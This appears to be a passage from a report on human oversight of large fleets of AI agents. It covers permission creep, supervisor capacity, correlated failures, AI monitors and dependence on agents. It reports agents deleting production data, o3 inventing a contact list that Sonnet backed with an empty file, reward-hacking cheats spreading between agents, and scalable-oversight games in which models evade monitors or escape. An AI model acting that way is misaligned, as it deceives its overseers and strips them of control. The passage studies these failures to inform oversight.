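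Another such case followed PocketOS. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and reportedly wiped a finished season.

### How limits loosen

People relax limits that get in their way. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing permission for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. Anthropic reports this share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Permission checks were off at the start of 25% of interactive sessions, and 62% of users had at some point either turned off the checks or told the program not to ask again about shell commands.

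Many of these permissions are much broader than they look. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python. A Python program can delete files, send data to a stranger or call a payment service, so the second kind of permission covers far more than the one tool it seems to. If both percentages refer to all active users, almost everyone with a standing permission has given the agent nearly unlimited power over their machine.

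Each permission probably made sense to the person who wrote it, because it saved them an interruption that day. But it stays in force for later tasks that nobody had in mind. The cybersecurity agencies describe how this could happen in a purchasing department. An organisation gives its purchasing agent broad access to finance, email and contracts "to reduce friction", and reviews these permissions only once, at the start. Other agents come to rely on it. An attacker who takes over a minor tool that the agent uses can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal, because every action comes from a trusted agent.

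Anthropic published the June figures to argue for its automated check, which ignores the broadest standing permissions when switched on. The figures also don't show how many users ran the agent in a sandbox, where switching off permission checks may do little harm. Still, they suggest that a firm shouldn't rely on limits that each employee can change. It could set limits at the bank, in the database or on the credential, where employees would need someone else's agreement to loosen them.

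### Agents need people to open accounts

Agents depend on people for legal standing as well as for money and computing power. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) points out that agents are not legal entities and that many services expect a human customer. For example, opening a Gmail account requires a phone number, and banks must verify their customers' identities. An agent therefore usually uses an account belonging to a person or firm, who can close it.

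Chan and colleagues want to build on this with *agent infrastructure*, meaning technical systems and shared protocols outside the agent that shape how it deals with others. They compare it to road safety, where driver training improves the driver, while traffic lights and speed cameras affect everyone on the road. Three of their proposals bear directly on limits:

- *Identity binding* links an agent to a person or company that can answer for it, as a number plate links a car to its driver. The name can stay hidden from everyone except authorised parties.
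- An *agent channel* is a separate entrance to a service for agents. During an incident, a bank could close this entrance while its human customers carried on as usual.
- A *rollback* reverses what an agent did, much as banks void fraudulent payments.

Rollbacks would help even the first firm to adopt them, whereas identifiers are useful only if other parties recognise them. But Chan and colleagues warn that easy reversal could make developers and users less careful. Merchants may also resist rollbacks, because they can't plan around sales that might be undone.

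A fourth proposal is certification, in which outside auditors would vouch for an agent's properties, such as which tools it can use. Chan and colleagues cite a discouraging precedent, evidence that websites with a privacy certificate from the company TRUSTe were significantly less trustworthy than websites without one.

Tracing an agent to its owner is still difficult. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a method that doesn't require every owner to register in advance. An investigator puts distinctive text, called a canary, where the agent will read it, and the company that supplies the agent searches its records for that text. In tests on real agents, this worked almost perfectly when nobody tried to evade it, and a subtler kind of canary still worked against people who did. But like other measures that rely on suppliers, it misses people who run a model on their own hardware.

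### When an agent has its own money

An agent that could earn and keep money would depend less on its owner's accounts. Suppose one of the firm's agents sells data cleaning to other companies for €200 a day and keeps the proceeds in a cryptocurrency wallet to which it has the only key. The firm's spending caps apply to its bank account, not to the wallet. After 30 days the wallet holds €6,000. If the agent's model and server cost €50 a day, it could keep running for 120 days after the firm stopped paying, as long as some company would sell it model access and a server. In Emerson's terms, the agent has found an alternative to the firm, so the firm has less power over it.

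The agent can't legally own the money, so presumably the firm or somebody else does. But a legal claim is of limited use to a firm that doesn't have the key. Chan and colleagues note that some scholars favour legal rights for sufficiently capable future agents. If those rights included owning property, the firm could lose its legal claim too.

A firm can avoid most of this by having customers pay it directly, and by requiring a person's signature as well as the agent's for any withdrawal. It can still let agents use money in limited ways. For example, an agent could place €5,000 in escrow with a neutral party, who pays it to a supplier if the agent breaks an agreement. This gives the supplier some security, and the agent can't spend the money on anything else. Chan and colleagues see such *commitment devices* as a way for agents to cooperate, but warn that an agent that misunderstands its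 user could commit funds to a project the user doesn't support.

### Do tight limits defeat the purpose?

Firms use agents to save people's time, and an agent that often has to stop because of a cap or a missing permission doesn't save much. The cybersecurity agencies accept some of this loss. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until security practices mature. If the firm followed this advice literally, it probably couldn't let agents pay its suppliers.

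IMDA describes a case in which an agent provided most of its benefit despite limits on what it could do. Dayos, a company that automates business software, replaced its system for internal IT requests with an agent. The company first scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review it. The agent handles 60% of requests without an engineer, including password resets. For another 30%, it finds the likely cause and proposes a fix, which an engineer has to approve. It doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. The new system took 45 days to introduce and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees.

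Dayos sells the platform behind this agent, and the case study gives no figures on how many mistakes the agent makes. The lowest tier also looks too generous, because reversibility is a good guide to risk only if people can also reverse the action's consequences. A password reset is easy to reverse, but an impostor who gets one from the agent can copy confidential files before anyone notices.

Whether a limit is worth having depends largely on how often it interrupts legitimate work. The €30,000 fleet cap does so about once in 2,000 days, and a 48-hour undo window hardly ever. If the firm also halved each agent's cap to €500, ten agents would need approval to exceed it on an average day. At ten minutes per request, a supervisor would spend 100 minutes a day on these approvals, which costs about €50 at €30 an hour. In return, the most that one faulty agent can lose in a day would fall by €500,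 while the worst case for the fleet would stay at €30,000. The lower cap would pay for itself only if it prevented a full €500 loss at least once every ten days. Supervisors might also approve some of the extra requests without reading them.

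## The number and speed of agents

Ten requests to exceed a spending cap take up less than two hours of a supervisor's day. But if the firm required approval for every action, its 200 agents would send 100,000 requests a day. Even at ten seconds each, which is too short to phone a supplier, reviewing them would take about 278 hours. The five supervisors work a total of 40 hours a day, and the firm would need 35 people working eight-hour days to do the reviews alone.

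Requiring approval only for the roughly 800 irreversible actions a day would greatly reduce the load. At three minutes each, the reviews would take up all of the supervisors' 40 hours. But the load grows in proportion to the number of agents and their speed. If the firm added 200 agents, or the existing ones became twice as fast, it would need five more supervisors.

Asking people for more approvals can make a firm less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as limited and argues that the safest policy sends people fewer requests than it could. Suppose the agents take ten harmful actions a day. A selective filter sends one supervisor 40 requests, including eight of the harmful actions. A cautious filter sends her 400, including all ten. If her catch rate falls from 17% to 5% after 50 requests, much as it did among Anthropic's testers, she stops about 1.4 harmful actions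 a day with the selective filter and about 0.65 with the cautious one. Attackers can exploit this by flooding a reviewer with harmless requests before sending a harmful one.

### How many agents one person can supervise

Robotics researchers faced a similar problem two decades ago. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood used "fan-out" to mean the number of robots one person can operate at once, and described the robots as giving "leverage to the user's attention". In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) calculate fan-out from two quantities. *Neglect time* is how long a robot can work alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. *Interaction time* is how long a person then needs to bring it back up.

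fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If an agent can work alone for 30 minutes and each check takes 5 minutes, one person can supervise 30/5 + 1 = 7 agents, because she has time to check six others while the first works alone.

Each supervisor at the firm has 40 agents. If each check takes five minutes, every agent would have to work safely alone for 39 × 5 = 195 minutes between checks. If the agents can work safely alone for only 30 minutes, each check can take at most about 46 seconds.

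Neglect time depends on how quickly an agent can do harm. If a faulty payment agent can lose more money in five minutes than the firm can accept, one person can supervise only two such agents. An agent that does everything twice as fast reaches the same loss in half the time, so a neglect time of 30 minutes becomes 15, and the supervisor can handle four agents instead of seven.

Long neglect times also make the checks harder. If each agent does its 500 daily actions during the supervisors' eight hours, it takes about 200 actions in the 195 minutes between checks. A five-minute check then allows 1.5 seconds per action, so the supervisor has to rely on totals, summaries and samples. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) cites evidence that people who only monitor a system detect failures later and need time to work out what state it is in. If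 catching up after three hours lengthens each check from five minutes to 15, the supervisor can handle 14 agents instead of 40.

### Queues, switching and unnoticed problems

The basic formula assumes that a supervisor notices each problem at once and is free to deal with it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, corrected this by adding the time a vehicle waits:

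fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

A vehicle may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because she hasn't noticed that it needs attention. If the firm's agents wait five minutes on average, a supervisor can handle 30/(5 + 5) + 1 = 4 of them instead of 7.

Cummings and Mitchell tested the correction in a simulation in which one operator supervised four military drones. Including the waits reduced the predicted capacity by up to 67%, mostly because operators lost track of what was happening. The reduction was 36% with a highly automated system that needed operators only for exceptions, so more automation helped, but operators could still fail to notice when they were needed.

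Agents wait much longer for a supervisor's attention as she runs out of spare time. If requests arrive at random and each takes five minutes, standard queueing theory puts the average wait at about 6 minutes when she is busy 70% of the time, 23 minutes at 90% and 48 minutes at 95%. The basic formula for how many agents she can handle assumes that she is busy all the time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. With that limit, the supervisor who could handle seven agents by the basic formula can handle four.

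Switching between agents takes time too. Crandall and colleagues point out that a robot's performance may keep falling while the operator works out what it has been doing. If a supervisor needs two minutes to remember what an agent was working on, a five-minute check takes seven minutes, and she can supervise only five agents instead of seven.

Agents could reduce the waits by asking fewer questions, but the right number is hard for any one agent to judge. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) describes two coding agents that need the same person at the same moment. One is preparing a daily sales report and asks which time zone determines when each business day starts and ends. If it could have worked this out itself, its question may delay another agent that can't proceed without an answer. Agents with plenty of other work may put more demand on the person, since they lose little by asking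 early and carrying on while they wait.

Nobody seems to have established a reliable fan-out for AI agents, meaning the number that one person can control at once. In the simulations that Cummings and Mitchell reviewed, people controlled between 1 and 12 aircraft. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that Olsen and Wood's users reached a plateau at about eight robots, but its own experiments found no plateau for some tasks. These figures may be too low for AI agents, which can report on their own work and often need less attention than those robots did. Still, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, treat the number of agents that an expert can reliably oversee as an open question, and expect it to vary with the task. A firm that assigns 40 agents to each supervisor therefore has little evidence that one person can oversee that many.

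### Identical agents that fail together

The fan-out formula also assumes that robots are independent of one another. If all 40 of a supervisor's agents need her at once, the last one waits 195 minutes.

Agents that run on the same model are quite likely to fail at the same time. Suppose each of a firm's 200 agents has a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If their faults are independent, about two fail on an average day, and ten or more almost never do. If they share one fault that shows up on 1% of days, the average is still two a day, but all 200 fail together about once every 100 days. The supervisors' ordinary experience would prepare them for scattered failures but not for all the agents failing at once. A cap on the whole fleet's spending limits how much money the firm can lose on such a day, but somebody still has to repair the work of 200 agents.

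Shared faults also make a second model's opinion less useful as a check. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, cites an evaluation of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The significance of that figure depends on how many wrong answers were available, since two models guessing among three wrong options would agree 33% of the time.

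Suppose two models are each wrong about 10% of invoices, and the firm pays when they agree. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong about 1% of the time and give the same wrong answer about 0.6% of the time, so the second model catches most of the errors. But if the second model is a copy of the first and repeats its mistakes, both models approve nearly all of the original errors.

Reid and colleagues recommend using different models, especially where one checks another. They also suggest having agents answer before seeing each other's answers, because models tend to adopt what appears to be the majority answer. Using different models helps less if they have learned from similar data, and most agents rely on one of three model families. A fault in one family could therefore affect many firms on the same day, including the suppliers and banks that a firm would turn to for help.

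### Instructions that lose their meaning

Large fleets often divide work by delegation, and an instruction can change each time one agent passes it to another. Suppose the firm's management tells a planning agent to pay small suppliers first unless an invoice is in dispute. The planning agent tells a scheduling agent to pay small suppliers first. The scheduling agent tells a payment agent to start with the small invoices. The payment agent follows its instruction exactly, so it pays a disputed €90 bill from a large supplier first and leaves a small supplier's €20,000 invoice until last.

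No agent here disobeyed or malfunctioned. Tomašev and colleagues borrow a term from management theory, the *zone of indifference*, for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. This zone is wide in current AI systems, since a model generally complies unless a request clearly violates its rules. Each agent in a long chain can therefore pass on a misunderstanding as an "unthinking router". Agents also tend to please whoever instructs them, which may discourage them from questioning an odd request.

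Small losses at each handover add up. If each handover preserves everything that matters 95% of the time, five in a row do so 77% of the time and ten do so 60% of the time. The 95% figure is invented, but Reid and colleagues cite a measurement by Barrak that supports the general idea. In a chain of agents that planned, executed and criticised a task, a flawed plan at the first step was the strongest predictor of failure, and later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

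Agents can also make an error look like a fact. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event, and OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name. The other agents took the file as evidence that the list existed. They searched for it over four days, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real, and each agent lost more than eight hours of work.

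Those models are old, and newer ones might well have noticed. But the case shows that one human correction may not be enough when the mistaken belief is stored in files and memories that agents keep rereading. It also shows that mixing models has limits, because this group already included different models.

Reid and colleagues suggest checking the final result against the original request, and passing instructions in a fixed format with a field for each condition. A field for exceptions would have made it harder for the planning agent to drop the exception for disputed invoices. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to stop and query an ambiguous request, or ask a person to confirm it. This would catch some misunderstandings, but it would add to the questions that supervisors already struggle to answer.

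### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that share their work can also pick up bad behaviour from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments (their plans were fixed in advance) with 20,111 agents. The agents solved programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty, so correct code failed it. An agent could honestly submit correct code anyway or report the fault, or it could cheat and break its instructions by writing code designed to pass the faulty test.

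In the team experiments, agents could open a record of the code that teammates had submitted, usually labelled as accepted or rejected. The main results for one model, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, come from several separate experiments:

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| A record with only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled accepted | 94% |
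| A cheat whose acceptance an audit had reversed | 68% |

In teams that started with an empty record, 133 of 408 agents (33%) cheated in the first round, with no earlier cheating to copy. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Among single agents given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that were not given it. The sentence was true and looks harmless, but agents seem to have treated it as permission to cheat.

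In one experiment, catching a cheat did not stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record, 59 (34%) cheated too, even though nearly all the cheats they saw were labeled as rejected. One explanation is that the record still showed agents a method that worked. A firm whose reviewer catches almost every cheat can therefore still have a good deal of cheating, unless it also removes the rejected work from view.

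Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on a problem over five rounds and saw the previous code of six neighbours, without any labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This comparison is weaker evidence than the label experiments, because Vaid did not choose which neighbours cheated, apart from the planted cheater. But the rise in cheating from one planted cheater is hard to explain without some copying.

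It is less clear whether the habit carries over to new work. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of new problems later in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents whose first record was empty. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rates were closer, at 39% and 32%. On the second problem in the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

Early warnings greatly reduced cheating. In teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody had warned the team, compared with 12 after one honest agent had warned it and 2 after two warnings. But once the cheat had been labelled as accepted in the record, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

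The models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat in 84 attempts and reported the faulty test every time. This suggests that training can prevent the behaviour, but Vaid tested only one Anthropic model. Vaid also mentions that Hu and colleagues found that an earlier one, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. All the tasks were programming problems that agents couldn't pass honestly, which gave them a strong incentive to cheat. A firm's agents would have a similar incentive if its payment software rejected legitimate invoices and they found a way round the check.

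If one of the firm's agents splits a large order to avoid the approval limit, and a tired supervisor approves the parts, other agents can see in the shared log that the trick was accepted. Mitchell and colleagues worried that careless approvals would corrupt agents through later training. In Vaid's experiments, the change happened within a few rounds, without retraining. Testing each agent alone before deployment would not have revealed it.

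### AI systems as supervisors

People can't read 100,000 actions a day, but AI systems can, and many AI developers already use them for this. A monitoring model doesn't get tired, it can check an action before it takes effect, and a firm can add more copies as it deploys more agents. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check caught far more dangerous commands than the human testers did.

An AI supervisor is also much faster to test than a human one. A firm that plants one error a day needs a month to get a rough idea of what share of errors a person catches, but it can give an AI supervisor 200 planted errors in an afternoon. If the AI catches 180 of them, it probably catches between 85% and 93% of errors of that kind.

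The case is weaker if the supervised system is more capable than its supervisor and is trying to get past it. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how the odds change. They had language models play four games in which a *Guard* tries to catch or contain a *Houdini*. From the results, they gave each model separate scores for the two roles, on the Elo scale used in chess. With a Guard's score *G* and a Houdini's score *H*, the Guard's chance of winning is

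1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

Equal players win half the time each, and a Guard 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time.

Engels and colleagues then compared these scores with each model's general capability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. From this they estimated how well a weaker Guard would do against a stronger Houdini. Their estimates also cover supervision in stages, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every stage has to succeed, so three stages that each work 80% of the time all succeed only 51% of the time. The table gives their estimates for a 400-point gap in general capability, using the best number of stages.

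| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

Success generally declines further as the gap widens. The figure for Debate is hardly better than chance, even though it is much higher than the others, because a judge guessing at random would be right 50% of the time.

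The games differed in who gained more from extra capability. In Debate, stronger judges did better, while stronger debaters were no better at misleading them. In Backdoor Code, Houdinis gained more than Guards, although stronger Houdinis mainly wrote backdoors that worked more often, not ones that were harder to detect. Engels and colleagues conclude that people should design oversight tasks so that the supervisor starts with an advantage and gains the most from extra capability.

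A small risk accumulates with repetition. If each new generation of models has a 10% chance of escaping supervision, and any escape is permanent, the chance that people are still in control falls below half after seven generations.

These estimates don't apply directly to the firm. Its monitor might be as capable as its agents, and most of the agents' harmful actions are mistakes that they don't try to hide. Engels and colleagues tested models that are now old and were only playing roles, and the code was simpler than real software. A real monitor may also have advantages that no Guard had, such as the bank's records or the power to revoke a password. The results are more relevant to AI developers, who may have to use older models that they trust more to supervise a new one.

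Newer evidence is mixed. The reviewer in Vaid's experiment rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but none of the agents in that test were trying to deceive their supervisor. The UK AI Security Institute found that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

### When the supervisor shares the fault

Even a very capable monitor may miss whatever the agents miss. Reid and colleagues warn that a language model used as a judge can make the same errors as the system it evaluates, or agree with it too readily. Agents trained on the judge's scores can also learn to exploit its weaknesses.

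Suppose the firm's agents take ten harmful actions a day and its monitor catches 90% of such actions in tests. If the monitor's misses are unrelated to the agents' mistakes, an average of one harmful action gets through each day. Now suppose that five of the ten come from a mistake that the monitor also makes, such as being wrong about which tax applies to foreign suppliers. The monitor misses all five and 10% of the other five, so an average of 5.5 get through. Tests with planted errors wouldn't reveal this unless somebody had thought to plant that particular error.

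Using another company's model as the monitor should help, and so should simple checks that don't use a model, such as comparing each bank account with an approved list. Human review is also useful because people's errors probably differ from a model's. With 40 hours a day, the supervisors could spend 15 minutes on each of 160 cases. They would probably learn more from reviewing cases where two different monitors disagree, and a random sample of others, than from skimming thousands of ordinary approvals.

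People then decide which monitors to trust, what the monitors look for and what happens after an alarm, instead of deciding on single actions. The Singapore Consensus points out that AI developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI internally, which may make it hard for people to verify the oversight system itself. If supervisors can't tell when a monitor has stopped working, they lose the knowledge they need to use any other means of control.

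### Autonomy earned by record

The companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus accepts that people can't approve every action in a long chain. It proposes human decisions at defined points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. The options are approval before the action, live monitoring, reviewing actions in batches, and oversight with AI assistance. Approval requirements can be relaxed for agents that have proved reliable, so that autonomy "is earned rather than granted by default". For chains of delegation, the report makes whoever runs the coordinating software responsible for coherent oversight of the whole chain.

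At the firm, an agent might need approval for every payment at first, then only for payments above €1,000, and later only for payments to new suppliers. This lets supervisors spend their time on the payments that matter most, and gives the firm a reason to collect evidence before removing a check.

Whether a clean record is enough to trust an agent depends on how much harm an error could do. If an agent makes 3,000 payments without an error, the firm can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 1 in 1,000. At 500 payments a day, this takes only six days. That record may be enough for small bills that suppliers would refund, but not if an error could ruin the firm. To show with the same confidence that such an error happens less than once in a million actions, the whole fleet would need a clean record of 3 million actions, which takes 30 days. Pooling the agents' records assumes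 that they are interchangeable, and interchangeable agents probably share the same faults.

A record also includes only the errors that somebody noticed, so an agent can look reliable for a long time if reviewers miss most dangerous actions. The record is specific to a particular agent and kind of work, so part of it no longer applies when the firm changes the model, gives the agent new tools or connects it to other agents. Vaid's agents seldom cheated when working alone but nearly always cheated after seeing a cheat accepted, so a good record from working alone would have been a poor guide to their behaviour in a team.

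### Law at machine speed

Some lawyers would rather build legal checks into how agents operate. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue that courts and regulators act too slowly and too late to govern agents, and that technical standards can identify an agent without establishing who is legally responsible for it. They propose an independent registry that links each AI system to an identified person or company. The system would carry legal documents that software can evaluate, and each act would be checked against those documents and current law before it goes ahead. Whoever gave the agent its authority could revoke it.

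Suppose a court freezes a supplier's assets at noon and a firm's AI agent tries to pay that supplier a minute later. Software that has received the order could refuse the payment before any supervisor hears about it. Unlike human approval, such a check works as well for 100,000 actions as for ten.

But it works best for rules with clear conditions. Much of the law depends on words such as "reasonable", and if a language model has to interpret them, the worry about shared faults applies again. Blycha and colleagues list drafting and participants outside the framework among the proposal's limits, and leave empirical testing for later. A registry would also need expert staff. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that governing agents effectively takes technical expertise and investment that governments currently struggle to provide.

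Rules that run at machine speed can block actions that somebody has already prohibited, while the Singapore approach reserves people's time for decisions the rules don't settle. A firm that used both would have fewer requests to review, but its supervisors might still be unable to keep up. Ashby's law implies that a few people can't respond separately to every kind of problem that a growing fleet of agents produces.

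Reid and colleagues want organisations to set a maximum review load for each reviewer and to track signs of overload, such as the age of the queue, the time spent on each request and the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. If the load exceeds the maximum, the organisation has to slow the system down, pause less important agents or add reviewers. Suppose the firm limits reviews to 70% of its supervisors' time. They can then handle 560 three-minute reviews a day, but the 200 agents generate 800. The firm would have to pause 60 agents or hire three more supervisors.

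## Dependence on agents

A firm with overloaded supervisors can pause 60 of its 200 agents only if it can manage without those 60. If it can't, it will still be able to stop them, but nobody will want to. People can lose leverage this way even if every agent obeys every command.

### When a stop is worth its cost

Suppose a warning suggests that the firm's agents are about to cause a harm of size *H*, and the warning has probability *p* of being right. Stopping the agents prevents the harm but costs *C*, whether or not the warning was right. Carrying on costs *pH* on average. The firm should therefore stop when

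*pH* > *C*, which is the same as *p* > *C*/*H*

If an agent could cause a firm €1 million of harm and stopping it costs €50,000, a risk above 5% justifies stopping it. If the firm has dismissed the staff who could take over the agent's work, and stopping it now costs €600,000, the threshold rises to 60%. The firm should then let the agent continue even with a 50% chance of losing €1 million.

Slow reactions raise the thresholds further. If the stop comes so late that it prevents only half the harm, the thresholds double to 10% and 120%. At 120%, the dependent firm would have no reason to stop even if it were certain the warning was correct.

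The rule applies only to a firm that cares about average losses alone. A firm that a €1 million loss would bankrupt should stop sooner. The rule also leaves out harm to other people unless somebody adds it to *H*. If €700,000 of the harm would fall on customers who can't claim it back, the firm would lose only €300,000, so it would not pay €600,000 to stop, even if the harm were certain.

The higher the threshold, the more warnings the firm ignores. Suppose it gets four warnings in a year, each about a separate €1 million harm, with probabilities of 10%, 20%, 40% and 70%.

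| | A stop costs €50,000 | A stop costs €600,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings that justify a stop | All four | Only the 70% one |
| Spent on stops | €200,000 | €600,000 |
| Average harm from ignored warnings | €0 | €700,000 |
| Total | €200,000 | €1,300,000 |

Dependence costs this firm €1.1 million in such a year, although its agents and its stop button are the same in both columns.

### How stopping becomes expensive

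The cost can rise in steps that each look like ordinary good management. The amounts below are invented.

| What happens | Added cost of a stop | Total cost | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks can still take over | | €50,000 | 5% |
| The clerks leave | €200,000 | €250,000 | 25% |
| The firm rebuilds its software around agents | €200,000 | €450,000 | 45% |
| Rivals adopt agents and keep them running | €150,000 | €600,000 | 60% |

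When clerks leave because an agent has taken over their work, the firm saves their wages every month. Stopping the agent would then cost more, but the firm pays that added cost only if it has to stop. The firm also loses what the clerks knew. A temporary worker can learn to enter a payment in a day, but may not know that one supplier bills in two instalments. Staff who stay can also lose skills they no longer practise.

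The loss of human skills can begin before agents are able to do the work. Firms and workers may stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over soon. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) calls this *anticipatory disinvestment*. Fewer people then have those skills, which makes the switch to AI more likely.

Agents also become harder to remove once software is designed on the assumption that they are present. A firm might promise suppliers an answer within seconds, or retire the screens on which clerks entered payments, which leaves staff who remember the old process without the tools to carry it out.

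A firm that stops its agents for a week while its competitors carry on may lose some customers for good. Emerson's account of power explains part of this dependence, since the firm has lost its alternatives to the agents, but the pressure from competitors comes from outside the relationship between the firm and its agents.

### What Anthropic's figures show

Anthropic publishes unusually detailed figures on how much it relies on its own agents. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, according to State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* (2026). The share was over 90% in September, according to an October securities filing. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from 1% in March, and worked with people on more than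 90% of it. About 30,000 agents were running on the company's main internal platform at any one time.

This is strong evidence of reliance, but it doesn't show how disruptive stopping would be. If Claude disappeared for a month, Anthropic would not lose 90% of its output. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed in a 2025 post that even when AI writes 90% of the code, engineers become less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of low-value code. Without Claude, people might also write the most important code themselves.

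Speed is a more useful measure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up the company's research. According to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the assessment found that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2, AI contributes about 0.8, and without it the pace would fall by 40%, to 1.2.

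Anthropic's own estimate leads to a similar figure. Its August risk report put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two. At a factor of two, losing the agents would halve the company's pace, so a month without them would set it back by roughly two weeks.

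These numbers are uncertain. The estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the result.

The calculation also assumes that staff could go straight back to working without agents, but staff who depend on agents may not be able to. One Anthropic employee, quoted by Winsome Marketing, described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". If many colleagues feel the same, the pace could fall well below 1.2 for a while. However, Anthropic did cut live web access for its internal evaluations in October, so it can still manage at least some partial stops. It could learn more by switching off the agents in a few teams for a week and measuring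 what those teams get done.

### Rivals who do not stop

For AI developers, the main disadvantage of slowing down may be losing ground to competitors. Altoona Mirror's *Research group* (2026) points out that METR's finding that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace came as the company's chief executive was calling for the technology to slow down. This need not be hypocrisy, because a company that stops alone falls behind while its competitors continue. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports the company's argument that one lab pausing alone would only change who leads.

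A joint stop costs each participant less. If the invented firm's rivals had to pause at the same time, it would not lose €150,000 of business to them, and its threshold would fall from 60% to 45%. This is a reason to want the option of a coordinated pause even if nobody expects to use it soon. Anthropic has argued for such an option, according to The Decoder, though no mechanism yet exists to verify that labs in several countries have slowed down.

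Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed an approach that needs less agreement. As Kaplan (2026) describes it in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, each lab would adopt common limits on its own and commit not to cross one until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a certain milestone. The limits would be based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the proposal and published his company's loss curve in return, but he also described drawbacks. One is that pretraining loss does not depend on the second stage, in which models learn skills such as coding, so a lab could stay within a loss limit and still make its agents much more capable.

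When labs make separate commitments, each also has a reason to break its own if a rival gets ahead. Published measurements would help, because a lab is more likely to hold back if it can see that the others are doing so.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

A single dependent firm can go bankrupt and leave the rest of society unharmed. Kulveit and colleagues argue that something similar could happen to economies, states and cultures, without any AI system seizing power. They make six claims:

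1. These systems broadly deliver what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them in line in two ways. They do it deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. They also do it without trying, because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If AI takes over that work, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Some systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
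5. Trouble spreads. A company that grows rich by replacing workers can use its money to influence laws and public opinion.
6. If these systems drift far enough together, people will no longer be able to command resources or influence outcomes, and may not even be able to keep themselves alive.

The argument depends mostly on the second claim. A government funded by its citizens' taxes has a reason to educate and listen to them, and one that relies on human soldiers must worry that they will refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues point to *rentier states*, which are funded by income such as oil revenue and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. A state funded by taxes from AI companies, with AI systems in its offices and army, might need its citizens even less.

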